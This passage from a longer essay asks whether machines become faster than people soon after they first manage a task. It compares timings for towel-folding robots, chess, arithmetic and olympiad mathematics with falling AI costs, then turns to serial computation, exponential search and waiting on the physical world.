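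Outsiders rarely time these robots. At the CES trade show in January 2026, LG's robot CLOiD took 30 seconds to fold one towel that a person had laid out for it, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*. In heise online's *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself* (2026), a reporter at the same show watched a Dyna Robotics robot that often needed up to five tries to catch a corner. The reporter didn't time it but had no doubt that human hands would be much faster.

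### How fast people fold

To turn these times into speed ratios, we need to know how long people take. *Video Dataset of Human Demonstrations of Folding Clothing For Robotic Folding*, by Verleysen, Biondina and wyffels, describes 8.5 hours of video of members of the public folding towels, shirts and hoodies. The video contains 1,000 folds, so each took at most 31 seconds on average. The average could be much lower, because the researchers filmed from several angles. If the 8.5 hours adds together footage from three cameras, people took about 10 seconds per fold.

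머니투데이's *손으로 접던 수건, 로봇이 척척"…런드리고, 자동화 설비 개발* (2026) reports that a new machine at a Korean laundry spreads out and stacks over 800 towels an hour, about 2.5 times as many as the mostly manual process it replaced. The old process therefore took about 11 seconds per towel, not including folding, though several people may have shared the work.

The table gives a ratio for a person who takes 10 seconds and for one who takes 30. Where researchers or makers published a success rate, the robot's time includes time lost on failed attempts.

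| Date | Robot and item | Seconds per finished item | Speed ratio if a person takes 10 seconds | Speed ratio if a person takes 30 seconds | Who timed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | PR2, unfamiliar towel | 1,478 | 0.007 | 0.02 | Researchers |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding, crumpled T-shirt | 88 to 117 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.26 to 0.34 | Researchers |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding, crumpled towel | 68 | 0.15 | 0.44 | Researchers |
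| August 2025 | Figure 02, towel | 22 | 0.45 | 1.4 | Maker |
| January 2026 | CLOiD, towel laid out by a person | 30 | 0.33 | 1.0 | Reporters |
| September 2026 | XYZ, garment | 26 | 0.38 | 1.2 | Maker |

People probably take less than 30 seconds, since otherwise Figure's robot would have overtaken them in August 2025, and a company that builds robots only for towels was still behind more than a year later. In late 2026, the French startup Gobano Robotics claimed that its robot had worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate. By Gobano's own figures, which Popular Science reports, it folded 68% as many towels as a worker would in the same time. This is the most useful ratio available because it compares people and robots on the same job, although Gobano says it put reliability ahead of speed. At that pace, the robot folds as many towels in 18 hours as a person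 would in about 12 hours, or one and a half working days.

Dyna's own comparison is harder to believe. The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* reports that the robot worked at 60% of human throughput, with 99.4% success. Eight hundred napkins in 24 hours is one every 108 seconds, so a person would need 65 seconds. Perhaps the fold was elaborate, or perhaps Dyna compared the robot's 24 hours with a person's eight-hour shift. In that case, a person takes 22 seconds per napkin and the robot works at 0.2 times human speed.

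Success rates are also hard to compare, because each company decides what counts as a good fold. *RoboFolDeX* (2026), a test for real robots, combines success and speed with a neatness score from 0 to 5, where 5 is close to careful human folding. Researchers still allow robots plenty of time. *χ0* (2026), for example, counts a T-shirt as a success if the robot flattens and folds it within three minutes.

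### Thinking time and moving time

In 2010, the robot had to find two corners of a towel before folding it, and this took much of its time. It photographed the towel from two viewpoints and matched the images point by point to work out the towel's shape. In the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), Abbeel explained that each match took two or three seconds, but the robot needed so many viewpoints that finding a corner took perhaps five minutes. Finding both corners therefore took about 10 of the 25 minutes, though the robot probably spent part of that time turning the towel.

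Abbeel's group then found a method that needed much less computing, though the robot had to grasp each garment again and again. The program started with a list of every garment the robot might be holding and every point where it might have gripped it. When the robot held the garment up, the program recorded only its lowest point or its outline and ruled out the possibilities that didn't fit.

By 2022, a laundry-folding robot could choose what to do in almost no time. SpeedFolding's network chooses an action in 0.126 seconds, about 1% of the estimated 12 seconds that the whole action takes. That estimate comes from comparing two versions of the network. A simpler version needed 5.1 smoothing actions and 134 seconds per T-shirt, while the full version needed 3.0 actions and 109 seconds, so each action avoided saved about 12 seconds. The full version's better choices saved 25 seconds per shirt,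 whereas an infinitely fast computer would have saved about half a second.

Avigal and colleagues also saved time by combining two actions. They noticed that the most effective fling held the shirt at the same two points as the first fold, so they had the robot go straight from the fling into the fold without letting go. Its time fell to 82 seconds. This worked only because they had told the robot the shirt's dimensions.

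Thinking time may matter again in newer robots, which use much larger models to turn camera images and instructions into movements. XYZ's robot now works out its next movement while it carries out the current one, so the arms spend less time waiting. XYZ also made the arms move faster, and it hasn't published how much time each change saved.

Robot arms can be slow even when a person does the thinking. In *WARP-RM* (2026), a robot has to pull a crumpled T-shirt out of a bin, flatten it, fold it and move it to a corner of the table. The time limit is 240 seconds, twice the length of the longest training demonstration. People usually give such demonstrations by steering the arms themselves, so a person controlling this robot probably needed up to two minutes. Some of the delay must therefore come from the arms, the grippers and the lack of touch.

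### Crumpled cloth and missed grips

A T-shirt crumples slightly differently each time it lands in the basket. A person quickly finds a sleeve or the collar, but according to Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?*, many robots have learned from images of flat clothes. People can also feel when fabric slips and tell at a glance that denim is heavier than silk. A robot often has to handle the cloth before it can plan a fold.

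Many robots plan a whole movement in advance and can't correct it if the cloth bunches up partway through. In a 2024 experiment that Knowable Magazine describes, this approach scored 0.41 at folding a rectangular cloth in half, where 1 means the two halves match exactly. A program that checked the cloth during the fold and adjusted the movement scored 0.83.

A robot loses far more time by missing a grip than by gripping slowly. SpeedFolding's grippers held on to familiar garments in more than 96% of actions, but when they lost a shirt while stretching it, the shirt could crumple again and the robot had to repeat earlier steps. The researchers also tried a well-known trick that people use to fold a flat T-shirt in about two seconds. When it worked, it saved the robot only 12 seconds, cutting the total from 109 to 97, because most of the time went into other steps. But the trick succeeded only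 53% of the time, so the robot folded about 20 shirts an hour with it and 31 without it.

Moving the arms faster makes grips less reliable. Financial News explains that higher speed causes vibration and larger errors, which matter more with cloth because it slips and has no fixed shape. XYZ's robot therefore moves quickly between grips and slows down to grasp or release. Safety limits speed too, since doubling an arm's speed quadruples its energy in a collision, and a robot in a home may have children nearby. A humanoid also has to keep its balance whenever it reaches across a table.

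Robots can move very fast when a task is fully predictable. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) reports that the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, which gives it a speed ratio of 1.1 at sprinting. The sprint was predictable because the finish line's location was known in advance and the track didn't change shape during the run.

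### Car parts and parcels

Robots avoid many of these problems when they handle rigid objects. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of its model Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany. The model controlled Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2, which took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

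We can't calculate a speed ratio for this work. *Mercedes-Benz Aktie* notes that the announcement doesn't give the number of parts the robot handled. The only speed figure comes from DeepMind's laboratory, where the model did tasks 20% to 30% faster than earlier versions. A task that used to take a minute would now take 46 to 50 seconds, but we don't know how long a worker would need. Someone also has to deal with the 4% of attempts that fail.

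BMW has been more open about a similar trial in South Carolina, where a Figure robot moves components from containers into trolleys. A BMW manager said in August 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

Figure's robots did much better in a parcel-sorting contest that the company organised in May. *Човекът срещу робота* (2026) reports that a person sorted 12,924 parcels in ten hours, while the robots sorted 12,732. Both took about 2.8 seconds per parcel, a speed ratio of 0.99. Folding a towel requires several good grips in a row, and the towel changes shape after each grip, so nearly matching a person's speed at sorting parcels doesn't mean the robots can do the same at folding laundry.

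### An unfinished case

Purpose-built machines already fold towels faster than people can. Girbau's *Industrial Laundries* advertises machines that fold up to 1,200 towels an hour, or one every three seconds. But until recently workers had to load each towel by hand. IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023) describes a robot system, VELUM, that loads 500 to 600 items an hour. FANUC, which makes VELUM's arms, puts the maximum at 700 in *Wäscherei Aschenbrenner GmbH*. Laundries that handle the same few items all day can therefore have machines do most of the job faster than people can.

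The slow stage has lasted unusually long for robots that fold with arms and grippers. In 2010, the PR2 took 50 to 150 times as long as a person. Its successors still haven't clearly caught up, whereas chess programs on PCs may have closed a similar gap in nine years.

Folding still looks more like an unfinished example of the pattern than an exception to it. The time per towel fell from 1,478 seconds in 2010 to 68 in 2022 and 22 in 2025, so speed doubled about every two and a half years. If Gobano's robot improved at that rate, it would match a worker in about a year and a half. This estimate is rough because the three times come from different robots, and the last comes from a maker's video. Matching people on towels would also leave out most of the chore. Fung points out that no robot can yet reliably sort, wash, hang, fold and iron a family's clothes, so there is no speed ratio to measure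 for the whole job. Even a robot that overtook people would be unlikely to become thousands of times faster than them, because its arms and the cloth still have to move.

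## Whether the cases add up to a rule

Seven of the tasks have timings good enough to compare. The speed ratios below compare machines with skilled people.

| Task | First success at any speed | Speed ratio then | Parity | Speed ratio now | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1640s | Unknown, but below 1 against experts | 1946 | Over 10 billion for multiplication | Electronic circuits replaced moving parts |
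| Next-day weather forecasts | 1950 | Below 1 | About 1952 | Unknown | Faster computers with more memory |
| Chess at a champion's level, on a PC | 1997 or earlier | 1/27,000 to 1/50 in 1997 | 2005 or 2006 | At least 10,000 | Better programs and faster processors |
| Software tasks of up to a few hours | Depends on the task | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps at first success | Several | Unknown |
| Short screen tasks | By 2025 | Below 0.04 on one edit | Not yet at equal quality | Unknown at equal quality | Better models that take fewer steps |
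| Olympiad mathematics | 2024 | At most 0.125 | 2025 | Unknown, probably at least 1 | Models that reason in ordinary language, in parallel |
| Folding towels with arms and grippers | 2010 | 0.007 to 0.02 | Not yet | About 0.7 | Less computing time and fewer repeated grips |

Nobody has measured Go, old ciphers or research mathematics well enough to fill in a similar row. Reasoning in text isn't a single task, but the machines in the rows for software, screen work and mathematics all depend on it.

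In every case with two measurements, the later ratio is higher, and in six of the seven cases a machine could do the work while skilled people were still faster. Some of this agreement among the cases is automatic, though. People don't get much faster, and anyone who builds a slower machine can keep using the old one, so the ratio at a fixed standard can hardly fall.

The cases differ in almost everything else. The slow stage lasted about a year in olympiad mathematics, two years in weather forecasting and three centuries in arithmetic. In towel folding it has lasted 16 years so far. Machines now do these tasks at speeds ranging from 0.7 to more than 10 billion times human speed.

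Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives a possible reason for this spread. In its thought experiment, a girl's parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it does a few operations a second however fast the computer is. People may do arithmetic and play chess in a similarly roundabout way, with brains that evolved for other things. Machines would then have the largest speed advantage on the tasks that suit brains least, which fits the order of the ratios. But the essay used the idea to explain why many people are so bad at chess, and didn't test it on speed.

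### At once, soon or eventually

Six of the seven cases contradict the boldest version of the rule, that machines are far faster than people as soon as they can do a task at all. This version fits the evidence better if we count only electronic computers, since ENIAC could from the start add 50,000 times faster than a person with a pencil. But ENIAC was slower than human forecasters at predicting the weather. At the 2024 olympiad, one Google system solved a geometry problem about 270 times faster than a student would, while another took three days on problems that students had nine hours to solve. Some tasks fit this version of the rule, but we can't assume that the next one will.

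A more modest version of the rule is that machines become faster than people soon after they first succeed at a task. If "soon" means within ten years, weather forecasting and olympiad mathematics fit, and software work probably does too. Arithmetic and towel folding don't fit, and it is too early to judge screen work. Chess fits if we start counting in 1997. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dates parity to 2005, when the program Shredder 9, running on an ordinary PC, passed the best human players. But an older PC might have played at a champion's level if given months for each move, which would make the slow stage longer.

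Becoming far faster than people takes longer than matching their speed. After 2006, chess programs' speed advantage over champions doubled about every 14 months. At that rate, they were 100 times faster than champions by around 2014, 17 years after PCs had been at least 50 times slower.

The most cautious version of the rule is that machines eventually become faster than people. No case could contradict it, because a machine that is still slower might catch up later, so it needs a deadline to be testable. One commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* suggested asking whether any task had stayed slow through a couple of decades of further work. Towel folding would be such a task if robots were still slower at it than people in 2030.

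### Is the rule a tautology?

The discussion under that post, which Ege Erdil published in January 2024, is the fullest debate about the rule. It began when a commenter wrote that AI had done every task it could do at all "far far faster than humans". The commenter argued that how fast a chip solves problems matters more than how many operations it performs. Computers were much faster than people at arithmetic when they could do nothing else, and AI now produced text and pictures much faster than writers and artists. This argument from experience is appealing because we don't need to know how thinking works to expect the next task to go the same way.

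Erdil rightly objected that "far far faster" lumps together very different speeds. Erdil estimated that a language model wrote about 20 words a second and a fast typist about one, while computers multiplied whole numbers at least 10 billion times faster than people. These two advantages differ by a factor of at least 500 million. Even if both belong to one pattern, we can't use it to predict whether the next machine will be 20 times or 10 billion times faster than people. Erdil also set aside the quality of the text, so the factor of 20 doesn't compare speeds at equal quality.

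Erdil's other objection was that the claim is a tautology, because people don't say AI can do a task until it beats the best humans in a reasonable time. Nobody announced that AI could play Go when programs played like good amateurs, although someone could have described those programs as superhuman but very slow. If "can do it" already means "can do it fast enough", it is no surprise that AI is fast at everything it can do.

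A commenter who rejected this pointed out that even a very slow solution needs an idea. Edgar Allan Poe had argued that a machine could not play chess even in principle, and until someone worked out how to search through possible moves, no amount of computation would have helped. The commenter thought the same was true of many things machine learning can now do. For instance, before neural networks learned to summarise documents well, nobody had a program that could have written equally good summaries even if it had run for a year. People therefore learned something new when they saw how fast the first successful system worked.

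The charge of tautology is fair for games such as chess and Go, where programmers had a slow method long before they had a fast one. It also applies to how people talk about success. But we can avoid it by counting a success as soon as a machine meets the human standard, however long it takes to do the task. How slow the machine was at that point, and how long it stayed slow, are then questions of fact.

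Erdil also proposed a version of the rule that isn't a tautology, and saw some truth in it. It holds that machines pass quickly from much slower than the best people to much faster as the extra computation they need to match those people falls steeply. In chess, PCs went from 50 times slower than a champion in 1997 to 10,000 times faster in 2021.

### Two narrower defences

Another commenter defended the weaker claim that whenever a machine learning system reaches human level at a task, it can do the task significantly faster than a person. This claim leaves out Deep Blue and other hand-written programs that can solve a problem by trying an enormous number of possibilities. The restriction makes sense because a trained network does a fixed amount of work in each pass, so it gives a good answer quickly if one pass is enough.

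The claim fitted the language models of early 2024, but not Google's AlphaProof, which took three days over olympiad problems that July. AlphaProof had learned from its own attempts, but it also searched for proofs. Someone in the same discussion had predicted that if AIs used search to improve their answers, they might again become slower than people at hard tasks while remaining faster at easy ones. Reasoning models also trade speed for better answers, and GPT-6 Astra takes about six times as long per task at its highest effort setting as at its lowest. The weaker claim is therefore false when an AI first succeeds at a task, although it may become true a year or two later.

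The two sides disagreed less on the practical question than they seemed to. One commenter expected AIs eventually to do everything involved in founding a company, from learning tax law to drafting job adverts, at least 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except when they had to wait for others. Erdil would probably have agreed that, for any given task, some AI system would one day be that much faster with unlimited computation.

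One commenter also argued that decades of hardware improvement would have sped up almost any program, so the history was bound to look favourable to machines, at least until recently. If processors double in speed every two years, they become about 1,000 times faster in 20 years, and a program that starts out 500 times slower than a person will overtake people without any new ideas.

This is a good reason not to treat the older cases as evidence about thinking in particular, but faster hardware doesn't explain all of the progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of the program Stockfish and estimated that computing power accounted for 30% to 50% of the improvement in computer chess, and better algorithms for the rest. Faster processors also do little to stop a robot from dropping a towel.

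### Which cases enter the record

A selection effect arises when only certain cases, such as successes, enter the record. If journalists reported on a machine only when it beat a champion at normal speed, their history of chess would start with Deep Blue in 1997, at a speed ratio of about 1, and leave out the PCs that would have needed hours or weeks for each move. A collection of such stories would contain no slow stages, even if every task had gone through one.

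A reader of the Slate Star Codex essay, alexsloat, described a bias in the other direction. We compare people with computers only where both seem to have a chance, so nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets. If a machine was a million times faster than people from the start, there was little reason to time the people carefully. Contests therefore overrepresent tasks in which people and machines were close for years.

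Tasks that machines still can't do are missing from the known cases too, and some of them may turn out to have the longest slow stages. Companies also choose which timings to publish. These biases don't all run in the same direction, and nobody knows how large they are, so the share of known cases that fit the rule isn't a reliable estimate of the probability that the next case will.

AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, avoids one of these biases in its work on games by starting from when programs played like beginners, not from when they beat a champion. The table combines estimates from AI Impacts (2020) with one for poker from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

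| Task | Range of human skill | Years machines took to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | Above average to superhuman | 18 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

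The games contradict Hendrycks's claim that capable AIs often become much better than any human almost immediately. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) found that machines usually needed decades to cross the human range, and that the clearest exceptions were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.

These figures are about skill, but they also bear on speed, because a slow machine can catch up by improving across only part of the human range of skill. Chess PCs took about nine years to overcome a 50-fold speed disadvantage, less than a fifth of the time machines took to cross the whole range. If catching up took a similar share of the time for recognising photographs, a slow machine would match a trained person's speed in about half a year.

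Slow progress in skill and in speed may also have a common cause. Slate Star Codex suggested that machines spend so long in the human range because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others. The self-driving cars of 2017 had very fast reflexes but struggled with ice and animals on the road. ENIAC's speed was similarly uneven. It calculated a forecast quickly, but people had to sort its punched cards.

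This check has its own selection effect. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* warns that most of its examples are board games, and that progress may be less gradual elsewhere. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that poker programs played almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so it is hard to say when they passed an average player.

Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster. By a very rough calculation, doubling the size of a person's brain would add 300 points to their chess rating, while doubling a chess program's hardware added only 30 to 60. Beginners and champions are about 2,100 points apart, so a program that improved only through better hardware would need 35 to 70 doublings to cross that range, while one that scaled like a brain would need seven.

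### Why a first success tends to be slow and costly

Developers who want to be first usually use all the computation they can afford. More computation tends to give better results, so there are always some tasks that the team with the largest budget can only just do. That team succeeds as soon as the cost of the task falls to what it is willing to pay, which may be far more than a person would charge for the same work.

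Whether the first success is also slow depends on how long the developers can wait. Deep Blue had about three minutes for each move, so IBM used 480 special chips to make it fast enough. Google could let AlphaProof run for three days because it didn't have to finish within the nine hours that human contestants get. If a task is easy to divide among many chips, the first success can be expensive without being slow.

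Some advances don't depend on a huge budget. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, examined how quickly the length of tasks that AIs can do grew under various limits on the AI's cost relative to a person's. Even under the strictest limit, the length doubled about every three months. This suggests that AIs also became more capable at an affordable cost, at least on the tasks in the data. Redwood Research cautioned that AIs may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make their work look cheaper than it is.

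### From falling costs to a date for parity

Once a machine has succeeded at a task, the cost of repeating the success usually falls quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of 13 a year over three years. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for about 0.04 cents.

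If the time a system needs fell as fast as its cost, we could calculate when it would match human speed. A system that starts out *k* times slower than a person and becomes *r* times faster each year would take log *k* / log *r* years. A system that starts out 100 times slower and becomes 13 times faster each year would take log 100 / log 13, or about 1.8 years.

The answer depends on which estimate of falling cost we use. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those values, the system that starts 100 times slower would reach parity in about 1.4 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study that found the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test, MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold a year on another, AIME 2024.

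Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied posted prices for 3,208 models and found a much slower fall. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by an estimated 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.1.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years to parity from 10 times slower | From 100 times slower | From 10,000 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (Roodman and Bye, at first) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
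| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years later) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 3.23-fold (AIME 2024) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.6 |

Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. This needn't contradict Roodman and Bye, who followed the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score. Last year's quality now costs much less, but a user who switches to a model that reasons longer may pay as much as before. Longer reasoning also takes more time, so that user may not get answers any sooner.

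In the cases with usable timings, machines have mostly gained speed more slowly than AI has become cheaper. Chess PCs improved roughly 1.5-fold a year while they made up their 50-fold disadvantage. At 13-fold a year, the rate at which AI has become cheaper, they would have closed the gap in a year and a half. Towel-folding robots improved about 1.3-fold a year. Only Olympiad mathematics comes close to the rate for costs, with machines becoming at least eight times faster in a year.

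### Why cost and speed can diverge

Cost and time fall together when a better model needs fewer tokens or less computation per token. But prices can also fall for reasons that save no time. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. A reader of their article, Nils H. Lehr, added that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. Cheaper chips and electricity also lower the cost of an answer without making it faster. Batching lowers the cost but slows each answer, while fast modes and parallel attempts save time but cost more.

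The science test shows how much more cost can fall than time. Roodman and Bye calculated that cost fell 725-fold between o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. If o3 took a minute per question and time fell by the same factor, Luna would have to answer in 0.08 seconds. At 100 tokens a second, it could write only eight tokens in that time.

For open-ended work, the price of a test answer also excludes much of what is needed to make the result usable. Another reader of the article, Mira, listed retries, the surrounding software, checking and human approval, and expected their combined cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. These steps also take time, so the whole job speeds up less than the agent does.

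## Reasons some tasks could stay slow for machines

Machines may stay slower than people at some tasks even as computing gets cheaper. Some problems need many steps in sequence, so adding chips doesn't help, and others need a search that soon becomes too large for any computer as the problem grows. Much work also has to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people. Even where an AI could answer quickly, its users may prefer a better answer that takes longer.

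### Steps that can't be shared out

In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest designed a puzzle to keep a time capsule at MIT closed for about 35 years. To solve it, a computer starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time dividing by a fixed number and keeping only the remainder. The trading firm Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* reproduces Rivest's small example, in which the fixed number is 253 and the ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The third result is 3 because 16 squared is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so ten people working together would be no faster than one. Rivest (2019) illustrates this in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

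Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems in machine learning require steps to be done in order, because each depends on earlier ones. In an easy Sudoku, a player can fill in many squares independently, while in a hard one the squares depend on one another. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding players speeds up only the easy ones.

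Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if, with a reasonable number of processors, the steps needed to solve it grow no faster than a power of log *N*, where *N* is the size of the problem. If the steps grow as the square of log *N*, for example, a problem with a million inputs needs about 400 steps. Problems that can't be shortened like this are inherently serial, and may need a million steps or more. Proposed examples include predicting where colliding particles will end up, choosing a series of actions and answering mathematical questions, since even a school word problem involves calculating some quantities before others.

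A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a language model has to write more tokens to take more steps in its core reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four mathematics tests in which longer chains of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

The theory assumes that some problems with reasonably fast solutions can't be made parallel, which most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The theory also describes a problem's hardest cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cases that come up in practice may be easier, or that an approximate answer may be enough.

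A bigger weakness in this argument for slow machines is that people also have to do the steps in sequence. Rivest's real puzzle used a 616-digit number, and squaring a number that long by hand takes around 190,000 single-digit multiplications. A person doing one a second would need more than two days without sleep. The PC that first solved the puzzle took about 1.3 microseconds per squaring, which is over 100 billion times faster. A machine can't save time by doing sequential steps in parallel, but it would be slower than a person only if its steps were slow or it needed far more of them.

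### Making each step faster

For decades, rising clock speeds made each step faster, but clock speeds have largely stopped rising. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) lists a Pentium 4 from February 2004 that ran at 3.2 billion cycles a second. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a current desktop processor, reaches 5.7 billion at most, according to Hardwareluxx's *AMD Zen 6*, an increase of less than 80% in over 20 years. Rivest had expected chips to reach about 10 billion by 2012. The main obstacle is that higher clock speeds need more power, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

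Processors kept improving in other ways. An Intel chip from 2011 had a slower clock than the Pentium 4 but scored almost four times as high on the same benchmark. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) found that scores on another standard test continued to rise between 2017 and 2024.

Specialised chips can be much faster. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot solved Rivest's puzzle in 2019 with an ordinary PC processor. By Rivest's account, this took three years and three months of computing. A team called Cryptophage needed two months, using a new squaring method on a programmable chip. Both did about 80 trillion squarings, but Cryptophage did each one nearly 20 times faster.

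A specialised chip can be fast even with a slow clock. An engineer at Jane Street designed one that runs at 65 million cycles a second but needs three cycles to square a number half as long as the one in Rivest's puzzle. The engineer estimated that a scaled-up version would have solved the original puzzle in a little over two months.

Faster steps would be especially useful in simulations of molecules. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) explains that each step in these simulations typically covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes about a trillion steps, or 32 years at 1,000 steps a second. Extra processors help only if they finish each step sooner, and researchers can divide the work only so far, because many simulations contain only tens or hundreds of thousands of atoms.

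*Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* (2022) reports that, in another kind of physical simulation, a wafer-sized chip from Cerebras completed steps 470 times faster than a conventional system with many processors. The chip still worked efficiently with only 50 grid cells per processor, while the conventional system needed over 15,000. If engineers could achieve the same gain for the molecule, the 32 years would shrink to 25 days.

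### Finding a shortcut

Some calculations that look serial have a shortcut. In Rivest's small example, anyone who knows that 253 is 11 times 23 can skip most of the sequence. They subtract 1 from each factor and multiply 10 by 22 to get 220. The ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power of 2^10, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 220 leaves a remainder of 144, so they can calculate 2^144 instead. Dividing that by 253 leaves a remainder of 71, as before. The shortcut saves little work in this example, but in the real puzzle it replaces 80 trillion squarings with about 2,100. Rivest could therefore check a solution easily, while Fabrot, who didn't know the factors, had to do all the squarings in sequence.

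*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) studies a shortcut that works for many more calculations. The computer guesses the results of all the steps at once. It then checks every guess against the one before it, all at the same time, and uses the mismatches to correct the whole sequence, repeating this until the guesses agree.

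Whether this saves time depends on whether small errors shrink or grow. Over *t* steps, an error changes by a factor of roughly e^(λ*t*), where λ depends on the system. If λ is negative, errors shrink, and the time needed for *T* steps grows no faster than the square of log *T*. If λ is positive, errors grow, and correcting them takes too long to be useful. With λ at 0.1, an error of one in a million grows to 1 in about 140 steps, and starting with a guess a thousand times more accurate delays this by only about 70 steps.

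A flight is predictable in this sense, since rough air rarely makes a plane land at the wrong airport. Weather is unpredictable because a tiny disturbance today can change next month's storms. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a dissertation on these methods, argues that they can speed up many calculations that researchers had considered inherently sequential.

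It isn't clear whether reasoning resembles systems that recover from small errors or systems that don't. A scientist who makes a small mistake early in a project often still reaches the right conclusion because later results expose the mistake, but one wrong line in a proof can make the rest worthless. The method also works by making small adjustments to numbers, which is harder to do with words.

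### Searches that grow exponentially

Finding the shortest round trip through 20 cities means choosing among about 6 × 10^16 routes, and adding a city multiplies that number by 20. Even if each extra city only doubled the work, a computer 1,000 times faster could handle just ten more cities in the same time. The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a sudden leap in machine intelligence. If most interesting problems become much harder as they get larger, a far more powerful AI might solve only slightly larger ones.

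*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this argument relies on worst cases and perfect answers. Companies routinely plan delivery routes, because most real cases are easier than the worst ones and a nearly perfect route is good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. People can also change a problem to suit a machine, such as by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots can always determine their position.

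Exponential growth makes problems harder for people too. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, gave volunteers two kinds of puzzle. In one, they had to decide whether any route through 20 cities was short enough; in the other, whether five on-off switches could be set to light every bulb in a row. Such puzzles are hardest for algorithms when the requirements are just strict enough that a solution is about as likely to exist as not. On these hardest puzzles, the volunteers took about 5 seconds longer with the routes and 16 seconds longer with the switches, and still made more mistakes.

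The switch puzzles took people 60 seconds on average, although five switches have only 32 possible settings. A computer can try all 32 in a few millionths of a second. So exponential search doesn't by itself make machines slower than people.

A task can stay slow for machines if people are better at judging which possibilities to ignore. Suppose a person considers two options at each step of a problem and a machine considers four, but the person examines one possibility a second and the machine a million. A 20-step problem takes both of them about 12 days. A 25-step problem takes the person just over a year and the machine 36 years. Chess programs on PCs in the 1990s were similarly faster but less selective than champions.

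Searches are usually easy to divide, so 100 machines could finish the 25-step problem in about four months. Better judgement would help far more, because a machine that considered only two options at each step would need 34 seconds. Exponential search therefore limits the speed of core reasoning mainly while machines are worse than people at choosing what to try.

### Waiting for the world

An AI that designs an experiment in a minute may still have to wait a month for the result. The wait slows the whole task but not the AI's reasoning. By Amdahl's law, if waiting takes up a share *w* of a project's time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster. If waiting takes up 40% of the time and the rest becomes 100 times faster, the project becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5, times faster.

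| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
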